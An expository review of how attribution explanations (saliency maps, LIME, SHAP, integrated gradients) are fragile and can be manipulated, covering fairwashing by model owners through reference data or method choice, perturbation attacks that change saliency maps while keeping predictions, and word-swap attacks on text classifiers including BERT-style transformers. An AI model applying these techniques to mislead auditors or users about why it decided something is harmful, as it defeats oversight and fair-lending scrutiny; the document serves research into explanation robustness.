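# Fragility and adversarial manipulation of attribution explanations

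## Attribution explanations and the ways they can be manipulated

An attribution is a list of scores, one per input feature, showing how much each feature contributed to a single prediction of a machine-learning model. For an image, the features are pixels, and people usually draw the scores as a heat map over the picture, called a saliency map. People use attributions because the models that predict best, such as deep neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees, are too complicated to interpret directly. Attributions can help a doctor check whether a diagnosis rests on a relevant part of a scan, a developer find out why a model went wrong, or a lender explain why it refused a loan. Since 2017, researchers have shown that attributions can change drastically while the predictions stay the same, and that a person with access to the right part of the process can often decide what the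 attribution will show.

Take a bank that refuses a loan. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, use a deliberately crude credit model whose score is

$$f(x) = 0.9\,x_{\text{gender}} + 0.1\,x_{\text{income}} + 0\,x_{\text{taxes}}$$

Gender is 1 for a man and −1 for a woman, income is on a comparable scale, and a higher score favours the applicant. Suppose a woman applies with an income of 0.5 and taxes of 0.2. Her score is −0.9 + 0.05 = −0.85, and the bank turns her down. An accurate attribution assigns almost all of this score to gender, which is a protected feature, meaning that decisions cannot lawfully or fairly be based on it.

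Three parties have a stake in that attribution. The bank owns the model and normally computes the scores itself. The applicant is affected by the decision but has only the letter. The auditor, who might be a regulator or a court's expert, wants to know whether the bank discriminates, but may only be able to send the model inputs and read the outputs. The example is simplified, but US creditors do have to state their principal reasons for a refusal. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) analyses a US bank's proposal to pick those reasons using a kind of attribution.

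### Four ways to compute an attribution

The simplest method is the gradient map, which scores each feature by the slope of the output in that feature:

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, justified the gradient map by analogy with linear models, where the weights show which pixels matter. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the network's output with respect to the pixels. One backward pass through the network computes all of them. For the bank's model, the gradient map is (0.9, 0.1, 0) for every applicant.

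A slope measures sensitivity at one point, which is not quite the same as contribution. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-feature example: a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At *x* = 2 the feature has plainly raised the output, yet the gradient there is 0. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the slopes along a straight line from a baseline input *x′* to the actual input:

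$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The baseline represents the absence of the features; for images it is often a black picture. With a baseline of 0 in the example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the full increase in the function's output. In general, the scores sum to *f(x)* − *f(x′)*. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this property especially desirable when the model's numerical output itself has consequences, as when it sets an insurance premium.

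Both methods need derivatives, and so some access to the model's insides. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, needs only the model's answers. It makes many altered copies *z* of the input, for instance by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of an image, runs the model on each copy, and fits a simple linear model *g* to the results:

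$$\min_{g}\;\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here *z′* records which parts of the input a copy retains, *D* is a distance, and the weight π is larger for copies closer to the original. Ω penalises complexity, in practice by capping the number of features that *g* may use. The fitted coefficients are the attribution. Explaining one prediction can take thousands of altered copies; Ribeiro and colleagues report timings with 5,000.

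SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Let *v(S)* be the model's average output when the features in a set *S* keep the applicant's values and all the others take values from reference data, a baseline input or a background sample. With *d* features, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

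$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

The bracket is the change in output when feature *i* joins the set *S*. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of *S* come before *i* if the features arrive in random order, so a feature's score is the average change in output when it arrives. The scores always add up to the prediction minus the average output on the reference data. For a linear model with weights *w*, the sum simplifies to the feature's weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the reference average. If the bank's reference sample averages zero on every feature, the refused applicant gets −0.9 for gender, +0.05 for income and 0 for taxes. These add up to −0.85, which equals the prediction minus the average output.

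The exact sum requires a value for every subset of features, so software approximates it. The common version, Kernel SHAP, samples subsets and fits a weighted linear regression, much as LIME does but with weights that recover the Shapley values.

### Artificial inputs and the data manifold

LIME and SHAP therefore explain a decision about a real person largely from the model's behaviour on people who do not exist. In the bank's data, taxes are always 0.4 times income, so every real applicant lies on a flat sheet inside the three-dimensional space of gender, income and taxes. This sheet is a simple case of a data manifold, the thin region of input space where real inputs lie; inputs outside it are off-manifold. If SHAP keeps the refused woman's income of 0.5 but takes taxes of 0.4 from a richer applicant in the reference data, the model has to score someone who pays 80 per cent tax. The mismatch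 between real and generated inputs is far larger for images, because natural pictures make up a tiny part of all possible arrangements of pixels.

Training constrains a model's behaviour on inputs that resemble its training data, but does little to constrain it elsewhere. Sundararajan and colleagues suspected in 2017 that Shapley methods would produce artefacts for this reason. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) compared the records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida with LIME-style altered copies. Even when the data was reduced to two dimensions, the copies had a visibly different distribution from the real records. An explanation built on such copies can reflect model behaviour that never affects a real defendant.

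Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by a conditional average, in which the absent features take only values that plausibly go with the present ones. This keeps the queries near the manifold, but conditional averages are hard to estimate, so people usually treat the features as independent, which can move the queries off the manifold again. Gradients have the same problem, because the derivative with respect to income holds taxes fixed, and changing income without changing taxes moves the input off the manifold.

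### What someone can alter

An attribution depends on an input, a model, a method, and usually some reference data. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) surveys more than 50 papers and classifies attacks by which of these they change. For most purposes, its ten types of attack reduce to four targets. Some attacks combine targets, for example by hiding a rule in the model that a pattern in the input triggers.

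| Target | Who could alter it | What stays fixed | Who is misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Whoever supplies or handles the input | The model, and its prediction to within a small margin | Anyone who relies on the explanation, including the model's owner |
| Model | The owner, or a contractor who trains it | Predictions on real data, nearly | Auditors, regulators, customers |
| Reference data | Whoever computes the attribution or supplies the sample | Model, input and prediction | Auditors and the person affected |
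| Choice of explanation | Whoever presents the explanation | Model, input and prediction | Auditors and the person affected |

Input manipulation differs from the other kinds because the bank or hospital may be the victim. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, set three conditions for it: the network's output stays about the same, the attribution comes close to a chosen target, and the change to the input is too small to notice. Studies differ in how closely the output must match the original. Dombrowski and colleagues keep all the class probabilities nearly constant, whereas Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, formally require only that the predicted label stay the same.

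Model manipulation is possible because two models can make the same predictions on real data but have different attributions. In the bank's data, taxes are always 0.4 times income, so a weight of 0.25 on taxes gives every real applicant the same score as a weight of 0.1 on income (0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1). The gradient map highlights taxes for the first model and income for the second.

Changing the reference data can do more than that without any change to the model. Suppose the bank compares the refused woman only with other women, whose income averages 1. She and the reference group now have the same gender, so gender's SHAP score is 0 and income's is −0.05. The arithmetic is right and the scores still add up, but they explain why she scored below other women, while the auditor wanted to know why she was refused. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, make the same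 point with the product of two features, *x₁x₂*, at the input (1, 1). Integrated gradients splits the credit equally between the features when the baseline is (0, 0), but gives it all to the second feature when the baseline is (1, 0). They conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions and that anyone who publishes an attribution should publish those assumptions with it.

Even when the reference is fixed, the model's owner can still choose the attribution method. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed integrated gradients, consider a model that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of zero and an input of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients credits the first number with the entire output, while the Shapley rule gives each number half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either method "somewhat subjective", so an owner who computes both can report the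 more convenient one without saying anything false.

### Fragile, manipulable, unfaithful

People use "unreliable" for three different defects of an attribution, which have different remedies. An attribution is fragile if it changes easily, whether or not anyone intends it to. It is manipulable if someone can deliberately control it, and unfaithful if it does not reflect what the model computes.

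Attribution explanations can be fragile even when no one is trying to manipulate them. When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly changed each pixel in a set of photographs by 8 units, on average fewer than 30 per cent of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000. Manipulation does not require fragility either. The bank's gradient map stays the same whatever an applicant's details are, yet the bank could still make gender disappear from a SHAP attribution through its choice of reference sample.

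A stable map can also be wrong. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, until nothing learned was left. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network, hardly changed. A map that looks the same for a trained network and a randomized one cannot be evidence of what the trained network learned. Conversely, a fragile map can be correct. Ghorbani and colleagues argue that when a tiny perturbation transforms a gradient map, the map accurately shows the network's sensitivity both before and after, because the sensitivity itself has changed.

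Stability is therefore no substitute for faithfulness. *φ-Table* (2025) cites work in which smoothing or robust training made attributions more stable without necessarily keeping them faithful. Some proposals still combine the two properties in a single score. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) has an auditor measure them separately, then take a weighted average as the trust score. With equal weights, an explainer that returned the same meaningless list for everyone would get half the maximum score from stability alone.

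Faithfulness is also the hardest of the three to measure. Shanklin and colleagues compare three published tests. "Sufficiency" keeps only the features that the explanation highlights and checks whether the prediction stays the same; "comprehensiveness" deletes those features and checks whether the prediction changes sharply; "infidelity" checks whether the scores predict how the output changes when the input does. For every pair of tests, they found cases in which the two tests rank the same two explanations in opposite order. Redundant features could cause such disagreement. If income and taxes carry the same information and either is enough for the prediction, an explanation that highlights only income does perfectly on sufficiency but fails comprehensiveness. A claim of unfaithfulness therefore has to be tied to a specific test, unless the case is as blatant as the scrambled network.

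### Measuring how far an attribution has moved

Claims that an attribution changed "drastically" rest on a few measures of similarity. Suppose another lender's model uses five features, and two alterations, A and B, turn the original attribution into the following:

| Feature | Original | After A | After B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Debt | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Years in job | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
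| Age | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Postcode | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Top-*k* overlap is the share of the *k* highest-scoring features that are still among the top *k* afterwards. For *k* = 2, the overlap is 50 per cent after A, because postcode has displaced income, and 100 per cent after B. This measure suits a refusal letter that names two reasons, but it ignores changes further down the list.

Spearman's rank correlation uses the whole order. With *dᵢ* the change in feature *i*'s rank and *n* the number of features, it is

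$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

which equals 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. The squared rank changes sum to 26 after A and 8 after B, so ρ is −0.3 and 0.6. Alteration B, which would leave a two-reason letter untouched, registers here as a considerable change.

For saliency maps many studies use the structural similarity index, SSIM, which compares two images patch by patch. For patches *a* and *b* with means μ, variances σ² and covariance σ_ab,

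$$\text{SSIM}=\frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b+c_1)(2\sigma_{ab}+c_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+c_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2)}$$

where *c₁* and *c₂* are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical patches score 1. If the five features formed a single patch and the constants were negligible, SSIM would be about −0.43 after A and 0.70 after B. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation gives the same figures here, because each alteration only shuffles the same five scores. Some studies add the mean squared error, which is 0.043 after A. That looks tiny for a change that replaced the main reason for a refusal, and on a map of many thousands of pixels whose scores sum to one, the figure is smaller still.

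The result of comparing attribution maps can depend on whether the comparison includes the signs of the scores. When Adebayo and colleagues randomized a network's weights, the integrated-gradients maps still resembled the originals, both visually and in rank correlation, as long as the comparison ignored whether scores were positive or negative. When the signs were included, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. For a photograph, the sign may affect only the colours used to display the map, but in a loan decision it shows whether a feature helped or hurt the applicant.

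## Input perturbations that change a saliency map but not the prediction

Researchers had known since 2013 that a change too small to see can make a neural network mislabel a photograph. In 2017 Ghorbani and colleagues turned the problem around and looked for small changes that leave the label alone but alter the saliency map. They stated the task as an optimisation problem:

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(\phi(x),\,\phi(x+\delta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon,\;\; \text{label}(x+\delta)=\text{label}(x)$$

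Here *x* is the original image, δ the change added to it, φ the attribution and *D* a measure of the difference between two attributions. No pixel value may change by more than ε, and the network must give the changed image the same label as the original. The main examples use ε = 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

Before comparing two maps, Ghorbani and colleagues took the absolute value of every score and divided it by the total. An attack therefore has to move importance from some pixels to others, because making the whole map uniformly fainter would leave the normalized scores unchanged.

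They defined *D* in three ways, each giving a different attack. The top-*k* attack lowers the total score of the *k* pixels that ranked highest at the start. If a perturbation reverses the scores in a strip of five pixels from 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0 to 0, 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the total for *k* = 1 falls from 0.6 to 0. The mass-centre attack shifts the map's centre of mass, the average pixel position weighted by score, as far as it can. In the strip, the centre moves from position 1.5 to 4.5. The targeted attack raises the total score inside a region the attacker picks. If the region is the last two pixels, the total rises from 0 to 0.9.

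All three attacks change the image in 300 small steps. Each step calculates how *D* would respond to a change in each pixel value, moves every value by half a unit in the direction that increases *D*, and clips any value that has passed the bound back to it. The attack then returns the image with the largest *D* among those whose predicted label did not change.

### Searching with a smooth copy of the network

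On many image classifiers this search gets stuck at once. They consist largely of ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. A network of such units is linear in pieces: the gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at the edges. A network with a single ReLU shows the difficulty:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_2+\text{relu}(x_1-x_2)$$

The output is the larger of the two inputs. At (1.00, 0.99) the gradient map is (1, 0), and at (0.99, 1.00) it is (0, 1), while the output is 1.00 at both points. Changing each input by 0.01 therefore moves all the attribution from one input to the other. But a search that starts at (1.00, 0.99) has no direction to follow, because any very small step leaves the map at exactly (1, 0).

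Ghorbani and colleagues therefore replaced ReLU during the search with softplus, a smooth curve that lies close to it:

$$\text{softplus}_\beta(x)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1+e^{\beta x}\big)$$

A larger β makes the smooth copy fit the original ReLU network more closely. With β = 100, the map at (1.00, 0.99) becomes (0.73, 0.27), and it shifts to (0.62, 0.38) when the gap between the two features halves. This gradual change gives the search a direction to follow. Only the search uses the smooth copy; the published results come from running the finished image through the original ReLU network.

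### How far the maps moved

Ghorbani and colleagues ran the attacks on 512 photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled pictures, that the compact classifier SqueezeNet had classified correctly. They explained its predictions with gradient maps, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a method that passes differences from a reference input back through the network. The top-*k* and mass-centre attacks reduced both the overlap in the top 1,000 pixels and the rank correlation far more than random noise did. Integrated gradients were the hardest to manipulate, but the attacks still worked on them. The attacks were less effective on CIFAR-10, which has much smaller pictures.

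Random noise alone displaced most of the top 1,000 pixels, but it changed scores only in small areas and left the overall shape of the maps much the same, so someone looking at the heat map might notice little. Ghorbani and colleagues found that shifts in the centre of mass matched visible changes better than overlap or rank correlation did. The mass-centre attack had the largest effect on that measure.

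The targeted attack was demonstrated only on individual examples, because each photograph needs its own target region. In one example, the network correctly recognises a trailer truck, and a perturbation of 8 units moves the highlighted area to a cloud above the truck in the maps from all three methods.

Explanations that point to training examples instead of pixels have the same weakness. Influence functions estimate how much each training example affected a prediction. On 200 test pictures of roses and sunflowers, an average of only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five after a perturbation of 8 units.

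### Reproducing any chosen map

Dombrowski and colleagues showed in 2019 that an attacker can dictate the entire map. Their program minimises a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}=\|\phi(x')-\phi^{t}\|^2+\gamma\,\|g(x')-g(x)\|^2$$

Here *x′* is the manipulated image, φᵗ is the target map, and *g* gives the network's outputs for all classes. The φ term pulls the map towards the target, the *g* term keeps the outputs close to their original values, and γ sets the balance between them. The loss does not penalise changes to the image. The search starts from the original image, and Dombrowski and colleagues checked afterwards that the result still looked like it.

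They tested six attribution methods on VGG-16, a widely used image classifier, with 100 images per method. For each run they picked two ImageNet photographs at random, computed the map of one, and altered the other to match that map, usually over 1,500 steps. Four of the methods were gradient maps, gradients multiplied by the input, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation. The other two were layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, and pattern attribution, which multiplies the network's weights by learned patterns on the way back. All the manipulated images kept their label, the median change in the output vector was about 0.001, and the new maps closely resembled their targets for every method. Gradient maps were about as easy to manipulate on three other networks, AlexNet, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121.

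In one demonstration, the saliency map of an ordinary photograph shows the text "this explanation was manipulated". In another, the map for a dog shows the outline of a cat. These examples show that an attacker can control the map, but the manipulation is too obvious to deceive anyone. A practical attacker would choose a subtler target, such as a highlight on healthy tissue next to a tumour. This is probably no harder, because the targets in these experiments came from unrelated photographs.

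### Attackers who see only outputs and maps

Ghorbani's and Dombrowski's attacks both require the network's weights. Tamam, Lapid and Sipper (2022), in *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, consider that unrealistic and assume an attacker who can only submit images and receive class probabilities and a saliency map. Their program uses 50,000 queries per image. It scores batches of randomly altered copies with a loss much like Dombrowski's, then concentrates each new batch around the more successful changes. They ran it on 100 pairs of images for each combination of network, dataset and attribution method, and every image kept its label.

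Gradient maps were the easiest to control. Guided Backpropagation was the hardest on VGG-16 and MobileNet but among the easiest on Inception-v3, so a method's resistance depends on the network. Guided Backpropagation would be a poor choice even where it is resistant, because it failed the random-weights test of Adebayo and colleagues.

On VGG-16 with ImageNet pictures, the mean squared error between the manipulated maps and their targets fell to about 10⁻¹⁰ for most methods. That error is still large relative to the scores if the scores in a map sum to one, as they do in Dombrowski's experiments. The average pixel of a 224 × 224 map then scores only 2 × 10⁻⁵, and a typical pixel misses its target by 10⁻⁵, or half the average score. Tamam and colleagues remark that a smaller distance did not always make the attack more convincing. Increasing the number of queries from 10,000 to 50,000 reduced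 the average error in the map by about a third on this network, but more than tripled the measured change to the picture.

### Text classifiers

Words are discrete, so an attacker who wants to manipulate the explanation of a text has to replace whole words. In *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022) swapped words for near-synonyms of the same part of speech and kept only swaps that preserved the predicted label. They tested five datasets, including news articles and film reviews, and six types of classifier, among them the pretrained transformers BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. The attack needs only the classifier's outputs and explanations. It substantially changed gradient maps, integrated gradients and attention weights. Transformers use attention weights to combine information from different words, and people often read these weights as an explanation.

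After a few substitutions in a news item about Romania's attempts to attract a US military base, the BERT-style word scores from integrated gradients had a correlation of −0.07 with the original scores. The classifier's confidence in the label "World" fell only from 0.99 to 0.97. In a film review, replacing "excitement" with "arousal" and "power" with "wattage" reduced the correlation to 0.18.

Ivankay and colleagues describe their changes as imperceptible, but the substitutions in the news item include "Clinton" for "Rumsfeld", which a reader who saw both versions would notice at once. An attribution should change somewhat when the meaning of the text changes, so part of the measured drop may be legitimate. The results on transfer are more worrying, because texts altered to disturb the explanations of one classifier also disturbed those of other classifiers and other attribution methods.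 An attacker may therefore not need access to the system under attack.

*Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (2021) reports a similar effect, in which explanations move gradually further from the original as the attack replaces more words. According to Baniecki and Biecek, the attack covered both LIME and integrated gradients. Methods that don't use gradients, such as LIME, can therefore also be fragile under small input changes.

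### Vision transformers and language models

Most of the image experiments above used convolutional networks, which process an image by building up from small neighbouring areas. Many newer systems are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and combine information across all of them. Two recent studies compared both kinds and got opposite results.

In *eXIAA*, Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025) reduced the attack to a single step that needs no access to the model's weights. They blended each photograph with a faint trace of a picture from the network's second most likely class. They tested ResNet-18, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, both trained on ImageNet. Their measure of change is the sum of the absolute changes in all scores, divided by the total of the original map. On this scale, two maps with equal totals can differ by at most 200 per cent. The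 table gives their results for DeepLIFT SHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks, at the faintest blend they tried. The left-hand column is the share of the second picture's positively scored values that they blended in, and "noise" is a random-noise baseline at the same setting.

| Share blended in | ResNet-18, attack | ResNet-18, noise | ViT-B/16, attack | ViT-B/16, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
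| 1% | 11.5% | 15.1% | 25.9% | 11.0% |
| 5% | 27.2% | 29.1% | 54.2% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 49.0% | 41.9% | 88.6% | 41.1% |
| 80% | 67.4% | 53.5% | 120.5% | 59.0% |

Pesce and colleagues' conclusion that the attack clearly outperforms noise holds for the transformer, where the attack changed the maps about twice as much as noise did. The evidence is weaker for ResNet-18, where noise changed the maps slightly more than the attack in the top two rows and the attack's advantage in the lower rows is modest. The attacker also cannot control what the new map will show. Confidence in the predicted class changed by about 2.5 percentage points or less in all cases.

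Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, searched for the small perturbation of each image that changed its gradient map most. They trained ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 from scratch on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. To compare two gradient maps, they scaled each to a vector of length 1 and measured the distance between them, which is 0 for identical directions and 2 for opposite ones. The average distance was 0.61 (an angle of about 36 degrees) for ResNet-50, with a wide spread, and 0.11 (about 6 degrees) for ViT-B/16. The networks classified 77 and 67 per cent of the validation images correctly, respectively. They didn't need a smooth copy of the network because they explained the logarithm of the class probability, which is a curved function even in a ReLU network.

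The transformer's maps were more fragile in one study and more stable in the other, but the experiments differ in too many ways to say why. Pesce and colleagues used networks trained on all of ImageNet and inserted fragments of real pictures. Mehrpanah and colleagues used a small dataset, replaced their transformer's usual smooth units with ReLU units, and allowed far smaller changes. Their perturbation, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, would change each value by less than 0.3 per cent of a standard deviation. This is a fraction of one brightness unit, compared with Ghorbani's 8. To rank the two architectures in general, researchers would need to compare them using the same training data and perturbations.

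Mehrpanah and colleagues also examined maps made from a transformer's attention weights. These maps behave differently from gradient maps. In a standard transformer, the weights that one image patch gives to all the patches sum to one, and the largest possible change depends on how concentrated the weights can become. In some of their examples, the attack made attention collapse onto a single patch. Training methods that stabilised gradient maps often failed to stabilise attention maps.

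There is little evidence about deliberate manipulation of explanations for language models that generate text. Baniecki and Biecek found relatively few studies of attacks on explanations of language models of any kind. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) comes closest to a test on a current type of model. It compares how an attribution method ranks matching words when the language model Phi-3 medium processes a sentence in the active voice and its rephrasing in the passive. The paper's proposed method gave more consistent rankings than the alternatives. But a method that passes this test of ordinary variation in wording could still fail against someone who searches for the most damaging paraphrase.

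### Who would do this, and what it takes

An attacker needs control over the input and a way to find out how the explanation responds to changes in the input. They also need a reason to want a correct prediction with a misleading explanation, which makes many scenarios implausible.

Ghorbani and colleagues describe an attacker who alters a medical scan so that the diagnosis stays the same but the saliency map highlights the wrong spot, leading a doctor to biopsy healthy tissue. They point out that such an attack might be especially hard to detect because the label has not changed. The harm would be serious, but the attacker would have to alter the scan before it reached the network, and anyone with that access could do damage more simply, such as by swapping two patients' files. The published attacks on medical-style explanations are best read as demonstrations of what is possible.

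A loan applicant is an even less likely attacker, because applicants want the loan and gain little from a different explanation of a refusal. An application also has only a few features, many of which the bank can check, so an applicant can't make the equivalent of a slight change to 50,000 pixels. And a refusal letter with two reasons doesn't provide the detailed feedback that Tamam's program received 50,000 times per image.

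Computer security is a more realistic setting, because attackers routinely create the input and an analyst may use the explanation to decide which alerts deserve attention. If a warning about a malicious file appears to rest on harmless features, the analyst may dismiss it as a false alarm. Baniecki and Biecek list a study of attacks on explanations for classifiers of PDF files, Android apps and network traffic. Some defences also inspect saliency maps automatically to detect tampered inputs, but Tamam and colleagues argue that their results cast doubt on this approach. Baniecki and Biecek also describe joint attacks, which change the prediction and control the explanation at the same time.

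People who write misleading text have a similar advantage. In the image experiments, the altered picture must look like the original, but someone writing a fake news article can choose any wording from the start, because readers have no earlier version to compare it with.

The image experiments measured maps, not decisions, so they do not show whether people would act on a manipulated explanation. Baniecki and Biecek summarise one relevant user study, in which 140 online participants gave 3,500 answers about whether a classifier had judged the sentiment of film reviews correctly. Altered explanations deceived many of them. The researchers had altered those explanations artificially, so the study shows that people can be misled, but not that a small change to the input is enough to mislead them.

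The model's owner has all the access that these attacks require. A bank, for example, could manipulate the sample cases it shows a regulator if the regulator lets it supply them. It could not do this if the regulator drew the cases from records of real decisions and could confirm that nobody had altered them. The bank would still have easier ways to manipulate the explanations, since it also controls the model and usually the reference data.

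Perturbations may also come from measurement bias rather than an attacker, as Ghorbani and colleagues mention. Two nearly identical scans of the same patient could produce quite different lists of top-ranked pixels, even if both heat maps highlight roughly the same area.

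## Why small input changes move attributions, and whether that is a fault

A gradient map is a list of slopes, so it changes whenever the slopes differ from one input to the next. For a smooth model *f* and a small change δ to the input, calculus gives a first estimate of the difference:

$$\nabla f(x+\delta)-\nabla f(x)\approx H\delta$$

*H* is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives. Its entry *H*ᵢⱼ measures how the slope in feature *i* changes with feature *j*. A linear model has a Hessian of zero, which is why the bank's gradient map is the same for every applicant.

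Ghorbani and colleagues apply this estimate to the simplest model that bends, *f(x)* = *g(w·x)*: a weighted sum of the inputs followed by a curve *g*. The score of feature *i* is *wᵢg′(w·x)*, and its relative change is

$$\frac{(H\delta)_i}{(\nabla f)_i}=\frac{g''(w\cdot x)}{g'(w\cdot x)}\;(w\cdot\delta)$$

If no feature may change by more than ε, the largest possible *w·δ* is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, reached by moving every feature by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. Data preprocessing and training tend to keep the length of *w* roughly fixed, so we can take it to be 1. With *d* equal weights, each is 1/√*d* and their absolute values sum to √*d*. That is 10 for 100 inputs and about 388 for a 224 × 224 colour image, which has 150,528 values. The same small change per input therefore moves the slopes about 39 times as far for the image as for the 100 inputs. This agrees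 with the weaker results of the attacks on CIFAR-10's small pictures. It also suggests that a loan model with a dozen features has much less of this kind of fragility. The growth depends on many features sharing the weight, because if one feature carried all of it, the sum would be 1 for any *d*.

In the simple model, the right-hand side of the formula does not depend on *i*, so all the scores grow or shrink in the same proportion and their ranking never changes. The perturbation that changes the scores most also changes the prediction most. The model therefore leaves out the important case an attacker needs, in which the ranking changes but the prediction does not. That requires a model with at least two nonlinear units.

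Suppose one unit sums the left half of a picture and another sums the right half, with totals *u* and *v*, and the output is softplus(*u*) + softplus(*v*) with β = 1. At *u* = *v* = 0, each half gets 50 per cent of the attribution. If *u* rises by *t* and *v* falls by *t*, their effects on the output cancel to first order, leaving a change proportional to *t*², but the slopes that determine the attribution move apart in proportion to *t*. At *t* = 0.5, the left half's share is 62 per cent, while the output has risen only from 1.39 to 1.45. If each unit spreads a weight vector of length 1 evenly over its half of a 224 × 224 colour image, this requires changing each value by less than half a brightness step (out of 255).

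A deep network has many units, and so many directions in which their effects on the output can cancel. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, Ghorbani and colleagues compared the direction that changes the attribution map fastest with the direction that changes the prediction fastest, and concluded that the two can be at right angles.

### Curvature of the surface of constant output

The Hessian estimate has little to offer for ReLU networks, whose second derivatives are zero everywhere except at the kinks. Dombrowski and colleagues use a geometric argument that handles the kinks better. An attacker who keeps the output constant moves along a surface on which the output has a single value, like a walker following a contour line on a hillside. The gradient is always perpendicular to this surface, so it can turn only as fast as the surface bends. Their theorem puts a limit on the turn:

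$$\|n(p)-n(p_0)\|\;\le\;|\lambda_{\max}|\,d_S(p,p_0)\;\le\;\beta C\,d_S(p,p_0)$$

Here *n* is the gradient scaled to length 1, which preserves the relative importance of the features. The distance *d_S* is the length of the shortest path between the two inputs along the surface, and λ_max is the largest curvature of the surface nearby. *C* depends on the network's weights. The theorem applies to networks with softplus units, in a neighbourhood where the surface is in one piece and the gradient's length is at least some positive number *c*.

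The proof bounds the second derivatives of the network by β times a constant built from the sizes of the weights. The curvature of the surface is the second derivative along the surface divided by the length of the gradient, so dividing the first bound by *c* bounds the curvature. Adding up the largest possible turn at each point of the shortest path then gives the result.

Suppose a model has two features and one of its contours is a circle of radius 0.01, which has a curvature of 1/0.01 = 100. At the rightmost point the scaled gradient is (1, 0), so the first feature gets all the attribution. Moving a quarter of the way round the circle, a distance of 0.0157, turns the gradient by 90 degrees to (0, 1), so the second feature gets all the attribution even though the output has not changed. The theorem bounds the change in attribution at 100 × 0.0157 = 1.57, and the distance between the two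 maps is √2, or about 1.41. On a contour of radius 1, the same move would turn the gradient by only 0.9 degrees.

ReLU networks are the extreme case because their contours have corners, where the curvature is infinite. The network that outputs the larger of two inputs has a right-angled contour, so its attribution map flips all at once. Replacing ReLU with softplus rounds the corner to a radius of about 0.014 when β = 100 and about 1.4 when β = 1. Defences that smooth the explanation rely on this rounding.

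The theorem gives only an upper limit, so low curvature rules out large changes over short distances, but high curvature allows them without guaranteeing them. The limit also uses distance along the surface, which can be much longer than the straight line between two inputs. If the surface is folded, two almost identical pictures can be far apart along it and have very different maps. The proof covers only gradient maps, but smoothness of the model helps other methods too. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) derives robustness guarantees for SHAP and two other methods from the model's local smoothness.

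### Blaming the network or the method

In all of these results, the instability comes from the model, which supports Ghorbani and colleagues' argument that the changing gradient maps are correct. On the small circular contour, for example, the model responds only to the first feature at one point and only to the second at the other.

A correct map can still mislead someone who uses it beyond the range in which it holds. The network that outputs the larger of its two inputs is again an example. At (1.00, 0.99) its gradient map is (1, 0). Lowering the first input by 0.5 lowers the output by only 0.01, because the second input is then the larger one, but someone relying on the map would predict a fall of 0.5. The map holds only for decreases of up to 0.01, and it does not show that limit.

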